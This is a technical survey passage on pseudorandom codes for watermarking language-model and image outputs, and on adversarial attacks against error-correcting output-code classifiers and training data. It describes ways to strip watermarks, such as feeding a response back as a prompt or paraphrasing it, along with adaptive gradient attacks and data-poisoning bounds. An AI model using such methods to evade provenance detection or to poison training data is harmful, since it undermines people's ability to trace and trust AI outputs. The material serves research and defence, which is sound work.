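Christ and Gunn proved that the detector tolerates errors chosen without knowledge of the key or of earlier codewords, but a real attacker can collect many outputs before choosing the errors. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) shows why this matters with an example from Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach. A model could watermark all its responses except those to prompts that already contain the watermark. An attacker who has seen no outputs can't exploit this exception, but one who has seen a response can paste it back in as a prompt and get text without a watermark.

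Alrabiah and colleagues prove that a slightly modified version of Christ and Gunn's code has no such weakness. They give the attacker a public encoding key, so it can produce as many codewords as it likes, and let it choose the random bits that go into the codeword under attack. The detector still recognises the codeword at any error rate below 1/2, and a version that carries a one-bit message decodes it correctly at any error rate below 1/4.

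Neither limit can be higher. An attacker who flips half the bits can turn a codeword into a random string. For the one-bit message, the midpoint attack works by flipping about 1/4 of the bits, because codewords for 0 and 1 look random and so differ in about half their positions. This attack doesn't apply to the detector without a message because there is no second message to confuse with the first.

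In the proof, the detector's checks are a random sample of the very large number of short checks consistent with the public key. Any error pattern that flips a fraction of the bits below 1/2 leaves noticeably more than half of all the consistent checks satisfied, so the same is almost certainly true of the sample. This holds even if the pattern depends on the public key. The proof of robustness needs no unproved assumption, and only the proof that codewords look random needs LPN. But an attacker who knows the secret checks can defeat the detector by flipping a chosen, vanishing fraction of the bits.

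An attacker may also be able to query the detector. If the detector accepts strings at varying distances from a codeword, its answers can reveal information about the key. Alrabiah and colleagues prevent this with a decoder that recovers the message and the random bits used to encode it, rebuilds the codeword, and rejects any string more than a fixed distance from that codeword. With a secret encoding key, the code is secure at error rates below 1/4, assuming the strong form of LPN.

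For images, Lee and Chang let the attacker submit one batch of queries before it receives the image whose watermark it must remove. They prove that no efficient attacker does noticeably better than random noise √2 times as large as the attacker's changes. This guarantee doesn't establish how much random noise the watermark survives. They also measure changes in the list of starting numbers, not in the pixels.

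### Insertions, deletions and rewriting

Alrabiah and colleagues' result covers only substitutions. That suits image watermarks, where the starting list has a fixed length, but people who edit text also insert and delete words. One inserted word shifts every word after it, so the detector applies its checks to the wrong positions.

Christ and Gunn handle random deletions by encoding each codeword bit as a block of random bits whose majority equals that bit. Losing a few random positions rarely changes the majority. For text, they must also assume that the output is varied enough for sampling errors to look like independent coin flips. Two recent codes tolerate edits that an attacker chooses deliberately.

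Christ and colleagues' 2025 code resembles Lipton's scrambling with a reusable key. The encoder shuffles the positions with one secret permutation, relabels the symbols at each position with another, and replaces a constant fraction of the symbols at random. They conjecture that the results look random even when there are many of them, which they call the permuted codes conjecture. They show that for some codes the conjecture would be false if the encoder skipped any one of the three steps.

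The resulting binary code survives a constant fraction of chosen insertions, deletions and substitutions, even if the attacker has unlimited computing time and the detection key. The limit on computation is needed only to make the codewords look random. However, the conjecture is new, and the construction has no public encoding key. The guaranteed tolerance for text is small, proportional to about α⁷, where α measures how unpredictable each token is. Halving α therefore divides the tolerance by about 128.

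In *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) construct codes with a public encoding key under the same assumptions as Christ and Gunn. Their binary codes tolerate only n^(1−c) edits in n bits, for some constant c above zero. With c = 1/2, that is 100 edits in 10,000 bits (1%), but only 1,000 in a million bits (0.1%).

Predictable text remains difficult to watermark. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, need only a constant fraction of tokens to be as unpredictable as a coin flip, whatever the size of the vocabulary. Their main result covers random substitutions at rates below 1/2. They also explain why no watermark on such text can survive every deliberate change to half the tokens. If each token is a fair choice between two words, an attacker who changes up to half the tokens can reach at least half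 of all possible texts. A detector that still accepted all of those would accept a random text at least half the time.

These results apply only to attackers who keep most of the model's wording, so none of them covers a thorough paraphrase. Christ and colleagues note that no watermark can survive every removal attack, because a capable enough attacker can write its own response.

### A codeword for each class

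Thomas Dietterich and Ghulum Bakiri introduced error-correcting output codes in the 1990s. The designer gives each class a codeword and trains one binary classifier for each bit. To label an image, the program picks the class whose codeword is nearest to the classifiers' output bits. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Philippon and Gagné, 2023) uses 16-bit codewords for ten classes. Any two codewords differ in at least 8 places, so the program can correct up to three wrong bits. If each bit were wrong independently 5% of the time, more than three would be wrong for about 0.7% of images.

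Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error correcting output codes improve probability estimation and adversarial robustness of deep neural networks*, proposed error-correcting output codes as a defence against deliberate changes. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes three main ideas behind the design. Codewords that are far apart should require an attacker to make larger changes, training an ensemble of networks should make errors in different bits less correlated, and a different final step should leave more room for uncertain outputs.

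Verma and Swami tested their networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change every colour value in an image by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best network reportedly still labelled 57.4% of the images correctly under strong attacks.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues suspected that the attacks had failed for technical reasons, because Verma and Swami had reported nearly 40% accuracy even when each pixel value could change by 0.5. Changes that large can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be right more than 10% of the time on ten equally common classes.

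The standard attacks follow the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to increase the network's error. In Verma and Swami's program, several steps in the calculation, including repeated logarithms, made the gradient numerically unstable. The attacks therefore missed damaging changes that did exist, a problem known as gradient masking.

Tramèr and colleagues removed these steps and attacked the raw outputs for the bits. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 20% with the same budget of 0.031. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, used five random starts, and kept any successful change found along the way. This reduced accuracy to below 5%.

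### One changed image, many wrong bits

Gradient masking explains why the defence had looked strong, but the code failed to correct the errors for a different reason, which is the order of events.

| Step | Watermark detection | Output codes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An encoder produces a codeword | A camera produces an image |
| 2 | The model turns it into text, with some errors | The attacker changes the image |
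| 3 | The attacker edits the text | The network computes every bit of a codeword from the changed image |
| 4 | The detector decodes the text | The program picks the nearest codeword |

In watermarking, the attacker's budget limits changes to the codeword to a number the decoder can tolerate. With output codes, the budget limits changes to the pixels, to which no encoder has added redundancy. Every output bit depends on the same pixels, so one small change to the image can flip many bits at once. The code would correct any three wrong bits, however strongly correlated, but the attacker is not limited to three. Similarly, if someone changed "WE ARE NOT READY" to "WE ARE NOW READY" before the sender encoded it, the receiver would decode the altered message without error.

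Philippon and Gagné's experiments support this explanation. Verma and Swami had saved computation by letting groups of four bits share most of their network layers. Philippon and Gagné varied the amount of sharing in their 16-bit code and tested each version on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031.

| Bits that share layers | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy under the same attack |
|---|---|---|
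| 4 | 88.5% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 7.1% |
| 1 (separate networks) | 85.8% | 26.4% |

When the outputs for different bits shared layers, attacked images most often produced about 8 wrong bits, the minimum distance between two codewords, as would happen if the network often output the complete codeword of a wrong class. No decoder can correct such an output, and rejecting outputs that aren't exact codewords wouldn't catch it either. With separate networks, attacked images typically produced closer to 4 wrong bits, the fewest that can cause a mistake.

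Longer codewords didn't help. Philippon and Gagné's 64-bit code can correct 15 wrong bits, but even with separate networks its accuracy fell to 23.6% under the most successful attack with the same budget. If the errors were independent and not too frequent, the longer code would do far better than the 16-bit one. Philippon and Gagné suggest the bits of their longer codes were less diverse.

Training on attacked images improved accuracy more. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (Song, Kang and Tay, 2019) combined output codes with this training, using the same altered images for every bit. Philippon and Gagné instead attacked each bit's network separately during training, which gave 41.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 34.2% when all bits shared the same images. They didn't train an ordinary network on attacked images for comparison,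 so it is unclear how much of the 41.6% is due to the code.

*Contrastive ECOC* (Chou and Chen, 2025) lets the network learn its codewords from the data. On CIFAR-10, its three versions kept between 2.4% and 14.5% accuracy under a standard gradient attack that reduced an ordinary network to 0%. Chou and Chen didn't try attacks adapted to the code, so the true figures may be lower, as they were for Verma and Swami.

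## Where corrupted codewords and perturbed inputs differ

In the comparison between a noisy channel and an attacked classifier, the label is the message, the input is the codeword and the classifier is the decoder. Output codes failed because the attacker changed the image before any encoding took place, and other parts of the comparison are also weaker than they look.

### Photographs have no encoder

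A sender can choose codewords that are far apart, so any labelling of them has a robust classifier, which decodes the input and looks up the label. Photographs contain some redundancy because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, but nobody designed that redundancy to keep pictures of cats far from pictures of dogs. Photographs also contain no signature that an attacker would have to forge.

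Garg and colleagues supply the missing encoder by attaching a signature and an encoded key to each input. They expect the objection that this is an ad hoc trick, and they agree that their result shows only that such a task exists. They reply that nobody had proved before that computational hardness could help robustness at all. They also see a reason to expect more, because the number of possible changes grows exponentially with the length of the input. There are more than 10^39 ways to flip 20 bits of a 784-bit image, and an efficient search might miss the damaging ones.

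The first reply is fair, but the second is weaker because a large search space doesn't make a search hard if something guides it. Attacks that follow the gradient quickly find damaging changes to photographs.

Some existing defences certify that no misclassified input exists within a certain distance of a given input, which protects against even computationally unbounded attackers. Garg and colleagues also suggest that a certificate covering only efficient attackers might extend to larger changes. The first open question in their conclusion is whether computational robustness is possible for natural problems such as image classification. *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* notes that most separations in learning theory have likewise not been proved for natural problems.

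Even in an artificial task, a signature may not be the best thing to attach. In the signed-image task, the image has a fixed length while the encoded key grows with n, so for large n the code that protects the key also has room for a copy of the image. A classifier that decodes this copy withstands every attacker with the same budget, including unbounded ones, and never has to reject an input. The signature's main advantage is that its length doesn't depend on the size of the image.

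Some applications, such as watermarking, do have an encoder. A camera could also sign its photographs, but that wouldn't help if someone put a sticker on a traffic sign before the camera took the picture.

### Messages are long and labels are short

A binary code of rate 1/2 with 10,000-bit codewords has to distinguish 2^5000 messages, while a classifier with two labels has to distinguish only two. If the input repeats the label 1,001 times, the classifier can tolerate any 500 changes, or 49.95% of the input. The limit of 1/4 for binary codes therefore has no direct counterpart in a task with two labels, and only the limit of one half from splicing remains.

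With more labels, the limit falls towards 1/4. Suppose there are M equally common labels, where M is even, and take one binary input with each label. At any position, at most M²/4 of the M(M − 1)/2 pairs of inputs can differ. On average, inputs with different labels therefore differ in at most a fraction M/(2(M − 1)) of their positions, and changing half of those positions in one input produces a midpoint between the two.

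| Number of labels | Largest share of changed bits that a task can tolerate |
|---|---|
| 2 | just under 50% |
| 4 | just under 33.3% |
| 10 | just under 27.8% |
| 1,000 | just under 25.03% |

A designer can get as close to these limits as desired without cryptography by giving each label a single codeword. Identifying one of 1,000 labels takes about 10 bits. In a 10,000-bit input, that is a rate of 0.001, at which ordinary binary codes can correct errors in about 24% of the bits.

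The separations for classifiers therefore concern one given classifier, the classifiers that an efficient learner can produce, or classifiers below a certain size. They don't overcome a limit that applies to every classifier for the task. Gluch and colleagues describe the signature result as if no classifier could withstand unbounded attackers, but Garg and colleagues proved something weaker. For instance, if the underlying task uses a pseudorandom function, a classifier with the secret key can ignore the signatures and withstand unbounded attackers too.

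Garg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can rule out a robust classifier for natural tasks without limiting the classifier's complexity. *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* later set such a limit.

One could still object that repeating a label requires knowing it, and an input that contains its own label hardly needs a classifier. By contrast, anyone can attach a signature to an unlabelled photograph. The objection therefore applies mainly to the two tasks that put the label in the input, one using repeated signatures and the other a list-decodable code.

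### When the correct label changes

A decoder has to return the message that was sent, whatever the received word looks like. If the sender wrote "WE ARE NOT READY", a receiver that outputs "WE ARE NOW READY" is wrong, even though its output is a valid sentence. A changed input, however, can have a different correct label from the original. If an attacker redraws a handwritten 3 as an 8, a classifier that answers 8 has correctly labeled the image it received, though not the original.

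Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, compare the definitions of a successful attack that researchers use. Let c(x) be the correct label of x. The definitions differ in what they compare with h(x′), the classifier's answer on the changed input. Two examples show how much this matters:

- **Majority:** The input is five random bits, the correct label is their majority, and the classifier always computes it correctly. The attacker may flip one bit.
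- **Overlong rule:** The input is 100 random bits. The correct label is 1 if the first two bits are both 1, but the classifier outputs 1 only if all 100 bits are 1.

| Definition | The attack succeeds if | Majority: share of inputs open to attack | Overlong rule: average number of flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | 62.5% | 50 |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | 62.5% | about 38 |
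| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | 0% | 1 |
| Both of the last two | h(x′) differs from c(x) and c(x′) | 0% | impossible for 3/4 of inputs |

In the first example, one flip can change the majority in 20 of the 32 strings. The first two definitions count this as a success for the attacker, even though the classifier is never wrong about the string it receives. In the second example, the classifier almost always outputs 0, and changing that takes about 50 flips. But making the first two bits 1 takes only one flip on average, and the output 0 is then wrong. Diochnos and colleagues report that a standard learning algorithm, FIND-S, produces overlong rules of this kind for many targets. They recommend the error-region definition because it guarantees that the changed input is misclassified.

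Garg and colleagues use the corrupted-instance definition, the one that matches decoding. The splicing argument depends on this definition because an input made from halves of two examples may have no correct label, and under the error-region definition no answer would then count as a mistake.

Garg and colleagues reply that the definitions are equivalent for images and voice, because small changes don't affect what people see or hear. Diochnos and colleagues call this condition truth proximity, and add that the prediction-change definition also requires the classifier to classify the original input correctly. The condition is reasonable for faint changes to a photograph, but much less so for the number of changes that codes tolerate. Changing a quarter of a 784-bit image means flipping 196 pixels, which is enough to redraw a digit.

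The choice of definition still matters in current work. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* gives its main guarantee for prediction changes and uses it to derive a guarantee for corrupted instances. The corrupted-instance risk is at most the prediction-change risk plus the classifier's ordinary error, so an accurate classifier whose predictions rarely change under perturbation does well under both definitions.

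### Small changes to every pixel

In coding, the channel can change only a limited number of symbols, but it can change each one by any amount. Attacks on image classifiers usually have the opposite limit. The CIFAR-10 attacks, for example, could change all 3,072 colour values in an image (32 × 32 pixels with three values each), but each by at most 0.031.

Suppose an attacker raises every value by the smallest possible step, 1/255, or about 0.004. This is an eighth of the budget, and nobody would notice it. If each value is one symbol, this changes all 3,072 symbols, and no code can recover a message from that.

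Counting bits doesn't help much. The image has 24,576 bits when stored as eight-bit numbers. Adding 1 to such a number flips about two bits on average because of carries, and going from 127 to 128 flips all eight. Changing every number by 1 therefore flips about 6,100 bits, or 25%, which is already the limit for unique decoding with ordinary binary codes.

Conversely, changing a few symbols can produce a large Euclidean distance, the measure in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so changing all 3,072 values by 0.031 is about as large as changing three values from 0 to 1. An attacker allowed to change 1% of the symbols could change 30 values by that much.

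A different representation can bring the two kinds of budget closer together. If a value of v steps is written as v ones followed by 255 − v zeros, one step changes one bit out of 255, and the full budget of 0.031 changes only about 3% of the bits. A code can correct well over that fraction of errors, but the images are still not codewords. Two images with different labels may be just as close in the new representation, and converting a changed image doesn't undo the change.

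Garg and colleagues use Hamming distance by default but note that their definitions work with any other distance. Their signature method can also be adapted. If the signature and key appear as extra black and white pixels (values 0 and 1), an attacker who can change each value by only 0.031 can't turn black into white, so the classifier recovers both by rounding, without an error-correcting code. An efficient attacker who changes the image would need to forge a match by finding a new image that fits the old signature. An unbounded attacker could probably find one, because up to 10^3,600 images lie within the limit and there are only about 10^77 signatures of 256 bits.

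The difference in distance measures is therefore a problem for the codes but not for the signatures. Even so, the adapted classifier rejects a photograph after the slightest harmless change.

### Inputs with independent positions

Limiting the attacker's computing time hardly helps in tasks where the input has a product distribution, meaning that each position is random and independent of the others, as in a string of fair coin flips. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) proved in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* that efficient attackers succeed in all such tasks if the classifier makes enough mistakes even without an attack.

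Suppose an input has n positions and the classifier mislabels a fraction μ of inputs when nobody attacks it. For any higher error rate ρ below 1, a polynomial-time attacker can raise the error to ρ by changing, on average, at most

(2/μ) · √(n · ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

positions. The attacker has to be able to run the classifier, look up the correct label of any input and draw fresh inputs, but it needs no knowledge of how the classifier works. The theorem uses the error-region definition, so the changed input is itself misclassified.

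The budget is sublinear, so it becomes a smaller share of the input as n grows. The formula gives a budget of about 460√n changes for raising the error from 1% to 99%. That is 46% of an input with a million positions and 4.6% of one with 100 million.

#### How the attack works

The attacker goes through the input from left to right. At each position, it estimates the chance that the finished input will be misclassified if all later positions are drawn afresh. It does this by completing the input at random many times and counting the errors. It then applies these rules, where τ is a small threshold:

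1. If some value at this position would raise the chance by at least τ, write that value.
2. Otherwise, if the existing value would lower the chance by at least τ, replace it with the best value found.
3. Otherwise, leave the position unchanged.

For example, suppose the input is five fair coin flips and the classifier is wrong whenever at least four of them are 1. The chance of this is 6/32, or about 19%. The attacker receives 01011 and uses a threshold of 10%.

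| Position | Original bit | Chance of an error if the bit is 0 | Chance of an error if the bit is 1 | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6% | 31% | change to 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 12.5% | 50% | keep 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 25% | 75% | change to 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 100% | keep 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% | keep 1 |

The attacker submits 11111, which the classifier gets wrong. It made two changes, although one would have been enough.

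The proof has to show that the attack usually succeeds and that it makes few changes. At the positions the attacker leaves alone, the chance moves up or down by less than about τ. These movements partly cancel, so over n positions they typically add up to about τ√n. If τ is small compared with μ/√n, they almost never bring the chance down from μ to zero. Each changed position raises the chance by about τ or more on average. Since the chance can't exceed 1, the attacker makes only about 1/τ changes.

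The attack runs in polynomial time, but the proven bound on that time grows as n^12, which is 10^36 steps for n = 1,000. The true running time may be far lower, but the attack as analysed is impractical, like the brute-force decoders in some of the codes.

#### Later improvements

The method fails when the classifier is very accurate. If μ is below about 1/√n, which is 0.1% for a million positions, the threshold has to be so small that the attacker may change every position. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, solve this by using ratios instead of differences. Their attacker changes a position if doing so multiplies the chance of an error by a certain factor, or if keeping the existing value would divide it by that factor. An increase from 0.01% to 0.02% then counts as a doubling, whereas the earlier attack might have ignored it.

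With this rule, an efficient attacker can start from any error rate ε that is at least 1 over some polynomial in n. It succeeds with probability 1 − δ after at most a constant times √(n · ln(1/(εδ))) changes, and in general no attack can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. An idealised attacker that knows every probability exactly always succeeds and makes at most √(2n · ln(1/ε)) changes on average.

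The following table compares the results for a million fair coin flips and a classifier that starts with an error rate of 1%.

| Result | Attacker | Error under attack | Number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diochnos and colleagues | unbounded | 99% | at most about 2,340 |
| Mahloujifar and Mahmoody | polynomial time | 99% | at most about 460,000 on average |
| Etesami and colleagues, idealised | knows every chance exactly | 100% | at most about 3,035 on average |

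The improved attack therefore removes most of the apparent advantage of limiting the attacker's computing time. Etesami and colleagues extend it to cases where changing some positions uses more of the budget than changing others, and to inputs with a Gaussian distribution when the budget limits the sum of all the changes. Garg and colleagues point out that the 2018 theorem doesn't cover budgets that limit the change to each value separately.

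#### Why there is no signature to forge

A signature has to depend on the rest of the input. In a product distribution the positions are independent, so no part of the input can serve as a signature on another part. Strings of fair coin flips, for example, are like a code of rate 1, in which every string is a codeword, so a receiver can't detect even a single error.

The flag ⋆ doesn't solve the problem, because the attack can target any set of inputs that is common enough, such as those the classifier mislabels without raising the flag.

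Both papers on this attack extend it to positions that depend on each other, but only for an attacker who intervenes while the input is being generated, so that later positions adapt to the attacker's changes. In the signed-image task, the signer would then sign the altered image. An attacker who receives a finished input has to forge the signature instead.

The pixels of a photograph aren't independent, and Etesami and colleagues say that their attacks don't rule out robust classifiers for images or voice. But a training set of a million independently collected photographs has a product distribution, in which each position is a complete labelled photograph.

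Mahloujifar and Mahmoody use this to attack the training data. Suppose a deterministic learning algorithm would mislabel one particular photograph after training on 10% of possible million-example training sets. By their formula, an attacker can raise the probability of that error to 99% by replacing an average of at most 46,000 examples, all with correctly labeled ones. But to estimate the probabilities, the attacker has to train the classifier repeatedly, which would take an extremely large amount of computation for a large model.
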